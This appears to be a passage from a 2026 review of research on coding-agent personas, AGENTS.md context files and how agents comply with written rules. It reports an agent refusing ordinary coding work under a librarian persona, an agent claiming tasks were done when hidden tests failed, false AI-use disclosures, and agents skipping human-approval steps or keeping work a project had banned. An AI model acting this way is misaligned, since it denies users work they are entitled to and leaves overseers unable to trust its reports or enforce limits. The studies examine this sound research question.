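L3M also keeps a better record of what the agent was told, because it stores the assembled system prompt as the first entry in a log that the agent can't rewrite. A Git commit identifies the wording of a profile, but the prompt also contains text from other sources, and an investigator may need all of it. The log omits some short model-specific notes that L3M adds to each request, so the log alone isn't enough to reproduce a request exactly.

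Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines, but it doesn't detect contradictions between instructions in different places. One branch might add "remove unused columns" and another "never remove a column without asking". Git could merge both without reporting a conflict, and every agent that adopted the persona would get both instructions, so the person who publishes a change has to read the whole persona and not just the new lines. Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to learn about L3M's tools and the cost of its reviews. That comparison doesn't show whether agents do better work when their personas can branch.

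## What role descriptions and project instructions do to the quality of the work

A profile for a database specialist might combine a role description, such as "you are an expert in database design", with project instructions, such as using npm and not editing the generated files. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately. There is very little evidence that a role description makes code more correct. Project instructions do change how an agent works, but it is much less clear that they help it complete more tasks.

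### Four personas, twelve coding tasks

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, from Bluebear Security, is the most careful test of personas in coding. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and decision rules before they collected data. They wrote three personas, each several paragraphs long. Maya is a senior engineer who likes structure and explicit interfaces. Ron is a minimalist who has worked at small startups. Linnea, the control, is a research librarian whose description matches the others in length but doesn't mention engineering. The fourth condition used a neutral system prompt with no persona.

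Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted twelve tasks five times under every condition, for a total of 480 completions. Each task was to restructure tangled code, fix a bug or write new code to a specification, in Python or TypeScript. The score was the share of automated tests that the code passed.

| Persona | Opus 4.8: tests passed | Opus 4.8: length of answer | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length of answer |
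|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | baseline | 0.97 | baseline |
| Maya, structured engineer | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea, librarian | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

No persona raised the score on either model, but the study could not have detected an improvement, so it does not refute instructions like "you are a senior engineer". If the Ron persona had prevented half of GPT-5.5's mistakes, which would be a remarkable effect, the score would have risen from 0.968 to 0.984. That difference is very hard to tell from chance with 60 answers per condition. The researchers acknowledge this. They wanted harder tasks, but found they could only get them by making the tasks artificially adversarial. A persona might still help with work that these models often get wrong, which is where a team would most want help.

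Both engineer personas scored slightly below the baseline on both models, and the preregistered test for "no meaningful difference" was inconclusive, so the study does not show that engineer personas are harmless either.

The librarian persona had a much larger effect. With it, 55 of Opus's 60 answers included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 contained no code at all. Those 12 scored zero, which alone would have lowered the average to about 0.74. The other 48 must have averaged about 0.84, so the answers with code also seem to have been somewhat worse, unless Opus refused the easier tasks more often. Linnea's text contained no instruction to hedge or decline, and GPT-5.5 produced no disclaimers or refusals when given the same text.

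The researchers counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, so that finding needs to be replicated. The comparison between the models also has a statistical problem, because five answers to the same task are not independent evidence. When the researchers treated the task as the unit of analysis, the difference in how personas affected the two models' correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine). But one model refused a dozen times and the other never did, which is hard to attribute to chance.

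A team is unlikely to give a coding job to a librarian persona, but when Copilot picks the agent, it could assign a bug fix to a vaguely described documentation writer. The study doesn't show whether that agent would decline. It tested only one non-engineering persona and looked at single answers, whereas a real agent can run the tests and see that it hasn't produced anything.

Ron's effect on code length may be the most useful result for someone writing a profile. His biography says his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. The model may have just followed that sentence, or it may have inferred brevity from the character, and the study's design can't separate the two. If the sentence caused the effect, a team could write "keep changes small" and leave out biographical details such as Ron's years at startups.

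### Expert roles outside coding

Persona research on other kinds of task has more room to find gains, and it finds some. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. One task consisted of computer science exam questions, but none asked for code. The role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, and in much of that share it made no significant difference. In one of the better results, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, in the role of a narrow specialist, got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

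The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green could lower its score, in the worst case by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers scored each model on its worst name or colour, so the results show the largest drop, not the typical one. Still, they are a reason to leave irrelevant personal details out of an agent profile. Explicitly telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones, which are now old.

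Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, suggest that whether a role helps or hurts depends on what the task draws on. They tested six models with twelve personas and found that roles helped where an answer's form or manner mattered. A "safety monitor" persona, for example, raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Roles hurt where the model had to recall facts or reason exactly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In a test of open-ended answers, coding scores fell by 0.65 on a ten-point scale.

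In one example, a model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it gave the correct answer, 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite of this coding result in two models trained on the output of a reasoning model. Every persona improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever its subject, and an expert in the relevant field did no better than a random one. The researchers conclude that the extra text helped by prompting longer reasoning, and that the stated expertise contributed little. Coding agents now usually run on models trained to reason, so these findings may apply to them better than the earlier coding result does. They offer little support for choosing a persona's job title carefully.

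A persona can also interfere with other instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which a user had assigned the model a role. They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. They added the same constraints to both versions, such as a fixed number of sentences or a required closing phrase, and used a program to check whether the answers met them.

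With the role, strict compliance with those constraints fell in all eight models. The drop was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of the answer and less for rules about its outer structure. Longer answers did not explain the decline.

When given a role, most of the models produced answers that a judging model rated as more expert. For a request to plan code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain injuries, one model without a role produced a generic prediction pipeline. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model's plan dealt with the shortage of positive cases in the data and included a warning that standard fluid treatment could be dangerous for these patients. The four Qwen models gained 18 to 20 points in expert depth, GPT-5.4 gained about 8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing.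 Claude's answers also became slightly less complete as working procedures or documents.

The loss of compliance matters for coding agents because their profiles typically put a persona directly above a list of rules. If the effect carried over, "you are a testing specialist" could make the agent less likely to obey the testing rules below it. But the loss was measured on chat tasks with artificial constraints, and none of these studies ran a coding agent on the same profile with and without its opening line. That experiment would be easy to run, and a platform team would learn more from it than from another benchmark of exam questions.

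Until someone tests this, I would treat the role line as optional and put the effort into describing the job. An instruction such as "Check each migration for a reversal script" gives the agent a task that a reviewer can verify. A role line such as "You are a world-class database engineer" may change the tone or length of the answer, but these studies give no good reason to expect better code from it.

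### Skills built from an expert's work

A stored skill can combine a role with knowledge, and Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, tried to separate their effects. The MIMEO tool collects a named expert's public writing and interviews and turns them into a skill file. Kassis, who works for the company that released the tool, tested files for four experts with a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. He compared them with a one-line persona, a profile that a model had written from memory, and no skill.

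The knowledge helped with recall. With the MIMEO file, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken, while no version without access to the sources answered more than 10. Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files, so a high score was almost guaranteed. A plain keyword search over that material answered 15 to 17, and the sample was too small to show that the file was better than the search.

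On the same 20 questions, the personas without sources led the agent to attribute the wrong position to the expert between one and four times, whereas the agent without a skill never did. The numbers are small, but the pattern was the same with all four grading models.

The agent found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks in every condition, including the one with no skill. As in the librarian study, scores were too high to leave much room for differences between conditions. The experts' manner was also barely detectable in the work. Judging models correctly identified which of the four experts' files the agent had loaded 25% to 31% of the time on these tasks, where chance is 25%. They did far better on short, open questions, so a persona that is obvious in conversation may be hard to detect once the agent has real material to work on.

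A skill also can't help unless the agent loads it. When Kassis left that choice to the agent, it loaded the skill in only 5 of 16 runs. He reports conflicting results from earlier evaluations of skills that contain procedures rather than a person's views. One found a large gain on tasks with automatic checks, and others found almost no effect on real software work.

### Do context files help agents finish tasks?

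*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is the largest test of project instructions described here. It uses 138 tasks built from past pull requests in 12 Python repositories whose developers had committed a context file. For each task, an agent received a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the pull request, and succeeded if its solution passed all the tests.

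Four agents each attempted every task once with no context file, once with the developers' file and once with a file the agent had generated using its own setup command. The agents, all on 2025 models, were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open-weight Qwen model.

Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five). Generated files lowered it by 2%, which chance could also easily explain. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Files that people write may therefore help modestly, but the results don't support accepting whatever the setup command produces.

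The files also made the agents more expensive to run. The paper's headline figure, a rise of over 20%, applies to the generated files, which added 23% on these tasks. For developer-written files the paper gives "at most 19%", but its costs per agent show that 19% is the average across the four agents. Codex with GPT-5.2 went from $0.38 to $0.54 a task, a rise of about 42%, although the margin of error on the $0.54 figure is $0.23.

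Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files when they had a context file. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with a developer-written file. The agents were therefore following the instructions, but the extra work cost money without producing many more correct solutions.

Descriptions of the repository were the least useful part of the files. Eight of the twelve developer-written files included an overview of the codebase, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with an overview as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for context files and reread them even though the harness had already put their text in its prompt.

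The tasks may have understated how much a good context file can help. The researchers had a model write a detailed description of each problem, with the expected behaviour and a specification, because many of the original issues were too vague to test. A developer who types "fix the payments bug" leaves much more for the context file to supply. The researchers also point out that Python is familiar to these models, and a file might matter more for an unusual language or toolchain.

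### A smaller test on newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and repeated every task three times. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects. The agents worked without a context file, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could open when needed.

Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with either form of context. Codex passed 58.8% without one, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki. None of these differences is significant, but the study was small. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a true effect of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take at least 120 tasks.

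Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative than the averages. He looked at solutions that had failed only a few tests, where one more piece of information might have been enough for a pass. One task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In another, the agent built an entire code optimisation correctly except for one bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in implementation, not knowledge of the repository. He reran two of the near misses with the real AGENTS.md files, and the files never turned a failure into a pass.

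That argument works for the second example but not entirely for the first. If a project always refreshes tokens early, someone could have written that in AGENTS.md. Khatri tested the files as he found them and leaves open whether a file written to supply a missing fact would help. He shows that three reasonably good files did not contain what these tasks needed.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which rules files did improve task success, so the literature contains more than null results.

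### Shorter runs

An agent that finishes the same job sooner is useful even if it succeeds no more often, and two of the tests found such savings. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell by 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output fell by 17%.

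They did not measure whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the tasks to check that the agent had made a real attempt, which would catch an empty answer but not a subtle bug. A faster run could in principle be less careful. Less output also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller bill, because the median number of input tokens rose by 3% and agents read far more text than they write.

The second test comes from the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the AGENTS.md format and so has an interest in the result. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave Copilot's command-line agent two tasks in a single repository, with and without a twelve-line file. When she ran each condition once, the run with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive on the harder task. She then ran each condition five times, and the median run with the file was 9% to 10% better on that task. On the other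 task, which was more loosely specified, the median run with the file took 27% less time and produced a 26% smaller change, which Griffiths attributes to the file's instruction to stay within the scope of the request.

Five runs of two tasks are too few to establish how large the benefit is, and Griffiths presents her results as one data point. The reversal is still useful because it shows that a developer who adds a file, tries one task and finds it slower has learned almost nothing about whether the file helps.

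### Why the results disagree

| Study | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 138, from 12 repositories | +2.4%, not significant | Cost up about 19% on average |
| Khatri | 15 or 17, from 3 repositories | No measurable difference | Mostly unchanged |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124, from 10 repositories | Not measured | Median time down 29% |
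| Griffiths | 2, from 1 repository | Not measured | Median time down 27% on one task, about 10% on the other |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The two that measured success found no clear effect on it, and the two that found faster runs did not measure success. These findings are compatible, since an agent could finish sooner and succeed just as often.

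The studies do conflict on effort, however. Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents take more steps and spend more, while Lulla and colleagues saw shorter runs and less output. Khatri suggests that different agents find different tasks hard, so a study of one agent may pick tasks on which a file can't make a difference. In his own data, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted had mixed results for only one of them, which supports the general point. But he describes the ETH study as a test of Claude agents, although three of its four agents were not Claude. One was Codex with GPT-5.2, very close to the Codex model that Lulla and colleagues used, so the choice of agent can't be the main explanation.

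Khatri also suggests that the runs were shorter because of the mechanics of adding text to a prompt. This explanation is hard to follow, because a longer prompt gives the model more to read and there is no obvious reason it would shorten the output.

Task size is a more likely explanation. Lulla and colleagues chose pull requests with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. The changes in the ETH study averaged 119 lines, and the largest had almost 2,000. On a two-minute job, an agent may spend much of its time finding the right command, so having the command in a file saves a lot. On a long job, the same saving is a small share of the total time, and an instruction to test thoroughly applies repeatedly.

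The contents of the files probably matter at least as much. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler among Khatri's projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With AGENTS.md in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. On another project, whose tests were fast, context made Claude Code slightly slower. The samples are small, and Khatri found the pattern only after looking for an explanation. But the results show how some instructions can save time while others, such as "run all tests before you finish", can add it, so an average over many files combines both effects.

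No study has varied task size and file contents while holding the agent fixed, so these explanations remain plausible guesses. The disagreement matters less to a team than it might seem, because the team can check the drawbacks of the particular instructions in its own file.

### What if the files are for conventions?

A supporter of context files could accept all of these numbers and object that success rates measure the wrong thing. A team writes "use uv, not pip" (both install Python packages) so that changes fit the project, but the hidden tests pass whichever tool the agent uses. A file could therefore do exactly what the team wanted without raising the success rate.

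The ETH data support part of this reply. Agents used uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Some of that gap must come from differences between projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But agents also used such tools more when the context file was present than when the researchers had removed it from the same repository, so the file itself had an effect. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that context files are useful for specifying unusual practices.

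Using the right tool is only one kind of convention, though, and the easiest to count. None of these four studies graded the finished code for naming, error handling or consistency with the surrounding design. Griffiths's finding of smaller changes is the closest evidence, since smaller changes are usually easier to review, but she didn't ask reviewers whether these were. How reliably agents obey individual rules is a separate question.

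An agent may also follow a convention without written instructions. Griffiths's file named a script and a configuration file that the agent should leave alone. No run touched either of them, even without her file, so her test doesn't show that the written boundary protected them. An agent can also see how the project names things from the code next to an edit, and a written style rule adds little where a formatter already enforces the style.

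The reply changes how to interpret the extra cost. If a file asks for more testing and the agent does more testing, the team got what it asked for, and whether that is worth 19% more depends on the project. But the reply doesn't justify the general descriptions that fill so many files. A folder overview is meant to help the agent find things, not to set a convention. The ETH study measured whether overviews help in this way and did not find that they do.

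Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the README doesn't already cover. That seems right for most teams, though they could also include a warning like opshin's about the slow test suite. To test whether its conventions file works, a team could run a dozen recent tasks several times each, with and without the file. A reviewer who doesn't know which changes were made with the file could then count the departures from the project's conventions.

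## How often agents follow written rules

Some teams rely on a rules file as a control, expecting it to limit what an agent does and not just inform it. This assumes that agents read the file in every session, follow what they read, and do so in the cases that matter. If all three assumptions held, a team could write "never remove a column without asking" in AGENTS.md and trust agents to comply.

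Researchers measure a compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which an agent followed a written rule, but they count cases differently. One study counts each function as a case, another counts each whole session, and a third calculates a rate for each rule and averages those rates. The rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### Do agents read the rules?

The harness automatically adds a context file to the prompt if the file has a name it looks for. But projects also keep rules in documents meant for human contributors. llama.cpp, an open-source project for running language models on ordinary computers, has rules in both places. Its AGENTS.md covers what agents must refuse or leave to a human, while its contributing guidelines and pull request template contain the requirements to disclose AI assistance and verify changes.

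In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for rules of this kind. They collected 455 rules about AI contributions from 102 open-source communities, then chose 106 real issues from 49 repositories where such a rule applied. The four agents that had to fix the issues and prepare pull requests were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

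Agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 runs where they had no extra prompting and the file did not load automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 happened in runs where the agent never opened the file.

A developer new to a project would usually check its contributing guidelines before submitting anything. Agents work from the issue towards a fix without reading the guidelines. A team can make sure the agent sees a rule by copying it into AGENTS.md, but the agent may still not obey it.

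### One rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) made sure the rule was in the prompt. They reused 86 of the ETH Zurich tasks and, at the end of each project's context file, added a one-line instruction to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the opening line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded the rule four ways and ran every task three times with each wording, on four combinations of harness and model.

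The table shows shortened versions of the wordings and the percentage of sessions that complied. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

| Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment" to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| With a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the marker to find agents' work | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
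| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibitive: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All four sentences require the same thing, but Sonnet 5 complied in 72% of sessions with the direct wording and 17% with the prohibitive one. Opus 5's compliance varied less, from 64% to 78%. A team that chose the prohibitive wording while using Opus 5 could lose most of the agent's compliance by switching to the cheaper Sonnet 5, even with the file unchanged.

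Agents followed rules with conditional wording less often than rules with direct wording in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies to what it is doing, and may overlook the rule as a result. Giving a reason for the rule had no consistent effect. It made no difference to Opus 5, lowered compliance for Sonnet 5, and raised it for gpt-oss-120b from a very low level.

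The two open-weight models stayed under 21% with every wording. They ran on a different harness, Qwen Code, so the low rates could come from the models, the harness or the combination.

Each style had only one sentence, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentence used. The prohibitive sentence is also unusual, because "never modify a function without the comment" indirectly requires an extra action, whereas a rule like "never commit secrets" only forbids one. Sonnet 5's poor result is a reason to avoid phrasing requirements as prohibitions, but it provides little evidence about plain prohibitions.

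A direct statement is the safest default, since no other wording clearly beat it on either Claude model. The rule takes no skill to follow, but even in the best result in the table, 22% of sessions had at least one unmarked function.

### File length, position and long sessions

When an agent ignores a rule, developers often blame the file's length or the rule's position in the middle of it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested these explanations with almost the same marker comment, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6. The study scored each function separately, so one omission didn't fail the whole session.

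With no context file, none of 1,669 functions carried the marker. With the rule near the top of a 250-line file, 67.7% did. The rule therefore caused the behaviour, which most studies of real projects can't establish. The agent still left the marker out of about a third of the functions.

Changing the file made little difference:

- As the file grew from 25 lines to 100, 250 and 500, compliance went from 60.0% to 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0%.
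- Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom lowered compliance from 67.7% to 61.8%.
- Adding an AGENTS.md gave 68.2%, and adding two further files in subfolders gave 61.7%.

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A second analysis found evidence that file length had no effect within this range. The evidence on position and on the number of files is weaker, and effects of up to about 6 percentage points remain possible. Long files still use more tokens, and some are much longer than 500 lines. But a team whose agents ignore a rule in a 300-line file probably won't fix the problem by cutting the file to 100 lines.

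How often agents followed the rule depended far more on the task than on the file. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a button component and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one of the five that mainly changed existing code, so the study can't show whether agents generally comply less often on such work.

An agent may break a rule even after noticing it. In the sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, about a tenth of the total, it still left the marker off 28% of the functions.

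McMillan also found that compliance tended to fall as a session went on. On average, the odds that a function carried the marker fell by 5.6% with each further function. If an agent had a 70% chance of marking one function, a steady decline at that rate would lower the chance to about 69% one function later and about 57% ten functions later.

The actual decline was uneven. On a task to build an analytics dashboard, the agent marked 98% of the functions in component files that were among the first three it wrote in a session, 66% of those in positions 4 to 15, and 14% of those in positions 16 to 23. On a task to add user login, the rate did not decline overall. In sessions where the agent missed any functions, it typically missed the fourth one first, then marked some later functions and missed others.

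McMillan noticed this pattern in the data, although the study wasn't designed to look for it, and calls for independent replication. Results from the second project and from Opus 4.6 went in the same direction. Each session had a single prompt, so the results don't show what happens over a day of conversation and compaction. They suggest that a reviewer who checks only the first few functions of a large change may overestimate how well the rest follows the rules.

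### Many rules at once

A real agent must follow dozens of instructions from the vendor's system prompt, the user, project files, skills and tool descriptions. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 217 coding tasks, with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks each, covering all of these sources. The main set contains no deliberate conflicts between instructions, so an agent could in principle pass every check.

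Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the eight models. It passed 86% of checks on average but passed all of them in only 28% of tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8, the weakest by both measures, passed 80% of checks and all of them in 10% of tasks. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise an 86% pass rate for a model that broke at least one instruction in nearly three-quarters of tasks.

Failures also cluster in some tasks. If each check had an independent 86% chance of passing, an agent would pass all 33 in under 1% of tasks. Opus 4.5 passed all 33 in 28%, so it must have failed several checks in others.

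The all-or-nothing score is harsh because a trivial lapse fails a task just as a serious one does. Models wrote the checklists, which people reviewed, and models judged the results. Opus 4.5's share of fully compliant tasks was 26%, 27% or 31% depending on the judging model, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the gap between the two measures. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

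When a team's AGENTS.md is long, an agent can follow a high share of the rules on average and still break at least one in most pull requests, and which rule it breaks matters more than the average.

### Rules in real projects

The experiments above used rules and tasks that researchers had set up. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) instead studied work that agents had already done in public projects. They compared 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories with 621 versions of context files, matching each commit to the version in force when the agent made it.

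A rule in a real file may not apply to a given commit, so the researchers needed a way to decide when it did. They first had a model extract 14,902 candidate instructions and keep the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and, when followed, left visible evidence in the code. "Run the linter" does not meet the last criterion, because the finished files look the same whether or not the agent ran it.

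For each remaining rule, another model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched another script's. This produced scripts for 4,123 rules.

The script also used the invented commits to decide which real commits a rule applied to. If the examples for a rule about naming functions contained only Python files, the script checked that rule only on real commits that touched a Python file. Rules that concerned just the commit message or branch name applied to every commit. In total, 2,053 rules applied to at least one commit.

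The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few rules were near the average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. Voria and colleagues conclude that checking a handful of rules reveals little about whether agents follow the others.

The split is probably less sharp than it looks, because a quarter of the rules had only one applicable commit, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But when the researchers looked only at rules with at least five applicable commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

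Faulty scripts can distort the results however many commits are checked. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 checked the rule correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If a file says that tests should have descriptive names, "such as `test_login_fails.py`", and the script requires that exact name, every commit will fail and agents will seem never to follow the rule. A script that passes everything will make it seem that they always follow it. In the controlled experiments, by contrast, agents often followed a rule in some places and broke it in others.

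Other errors push the average in different directions. File type is a crude test of relevance, and most of the scripts reported compliance when they had nothing to check, which inflates the rate. But the scripts checked whole files, not just the agent's edits, so they could count an existing violation against the agent. The net effect of these errors is unknown, so 59.8% is best treated as a rough figure.

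There was also no comparison with agents that lacked the file. Some of the 54.4% are presumably rules that agents would have satisfied without it, such as a naming style that the surrounding code already uses.

Agents followed rules about implementation, such as naming and code structure, at an average rate of 63.6%, and rules about testing at 49.2%. This was the only difference between categories that remained when the researchers excluded rules that applied to few commits. Copilot had a higher rate than Claude Code, 66.0% against 52.2%, but the two worked on different projects with different rules, so these rates can't be used to rank the agents.

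### Rules that stand in the way of the task

Adding a marker comment takes an agent almost no effort. Rules matter most when following them means extra work or giving up on the task. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rules that differ in this respect. They measured how often each agent followed the rule without help, then again with the rule quoted word for word in AGENTS.md. Separately, when an unaided run broke a rule, they sent the agent one message naming the rule and asking it to fix the violation.

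| What the rule requires | Compliance without help | With the rule quoted in AGENTS.md | Failed runs repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run certain checks before submitting | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Make no AI contribution at all | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a particular step to a human | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The ranges cover the four agents. The row on required checks is the clearest evidence that agents don't necessarily follow rules they have read. GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92% of runs both without help and with the rule in its prompt, so its high rate reflects its default behaviour more than the project's rules. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 42%, and GPT-5.3-Codex went from 4% to 8%, a difference of one run. According to the paper's introduction, reminders and quotations restored this behaviour, but in its results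 only the message afterwards did.

Quoting the rule worked better for disclosure, raising the rate from 37% to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. Some disclosures by GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek falsely credited the work to Claude, an error that a check only for the presence of a disclosure would have missed.

When a project banned AI contributions, no agent refused the work unprompted. When the ban was quoted to them, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. After being told of the violation, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work but resist those that undo it, perhaps because their training rewards finishing and never stopping.

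The user had asked for a fix, and under the AGENTS.md conventions a user's request overrides the file, so an agent that complied instead of refusing may have been doing what its designers intended. The scoring was also strict. An agent that prepared the fix and warned the developer about the ban would still have failed, although many developers would find that more useful than a refusal.

This defence applies better to the agent's first attempt than to what it did after the correction, when it kept its work despite a direct message about the ban. But the paper describes that message in one place as a request to fix the submission and in another as a request to withdraw it. The exact wording matters because an agent could reasonably try to fix a submission without abandoning it.

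Few companies ban agents from their own code, but many want a human to approve a database migration or a release. The closest match is the row on leaving a step to a human, which is based on only nine or ten runs per agent. No agent complied without help, and only DeepSeek complied after the message, in three of nine runs. With so few runs, the true compliance rate could be as high as a third for some agents, which is still far too low for a team to rely on an instruction like "ask before you deploy".

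### When two rules conflict

An agent can't follow all its written rules when they conflict. McMillan tested this by instructing an agent in CLAUDE.md to put a marker comment inside each function, and in AGENTS.md to keep such comments out of function bodies. The agent used the marker in 64.1% of functions with the contradiction and 63.7% without it.

That result would reassure only the person who wrote the marker rule. The agent had both instructions in its prompt, and they conflicted, so it broke one of them in every function. Whoever wrote the AGENTS.md rule would have found it broken in almost two-thirds of the functions, with no explanation. The test covered only one pair of rules, and the marker rule may have prevailed partly because it was more specific.

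An accidental conflict in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did more damage. Sandeep Dhuri, an independent researcher, gave four agents a 278-word rules file and a series of small programming tasks, then checked the results with tests the agents couldn't read. One rule was to implement exactly what each task asked. Another was to make the program require a unique key with any request that a caller might send twice, such as a payment, so that the program could recognise a repeat and not charge someone twice.

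The tasks didn't mention such keys. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode mostly kept to the task, and their scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points when they had the file. Codex CLI added the key requirement to parts of the program that the task hadn't named. The hidden tests never supplied a key, so the program rejected their requests. Codex's average score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. It scored 100% with a neutral file of similar length, which suggests that the rules themselves caused the drop.

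In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In one of these steps, after building a feature for issuing access keys, it reported that all 17 tests passed. That was true of the tests it could run, but the feature passed only one of the three hidden tests. A developer relying on the report would not have learned that the program now rejected ordinary requests.

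Codex followed another rule in the file, which was to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was unclear. By that standard, it may have complied best of the four agents. The hidden tests were based on the author's interpretation, under which the task took priority. If the team had wanted keys everywhere, the other three agents would have been wrong.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each agent attempted each combination of task and file only once, so another run might have gone differently. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, because each task had three steps and an early mistake carried over into the later ones. The repositories were very small, with 57 to 123 lines in the main application file, and one person wrote the rules and tests and scored the results. The study does show that capable agents can read the same short file and build programs that behave differently.

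The study also tested security boundaries. Agents rarely attempted a forbidden action, but the study had too few runs to show whether the rules file made a difference.

A team can look for such conflicts before its agents encounter them. For every rule that adds a requirement, someone should ask what the agent ought to do when the task doesn't mention that requirement. In this case, naming the payment requests that needed a key would have removed most of the doubt.

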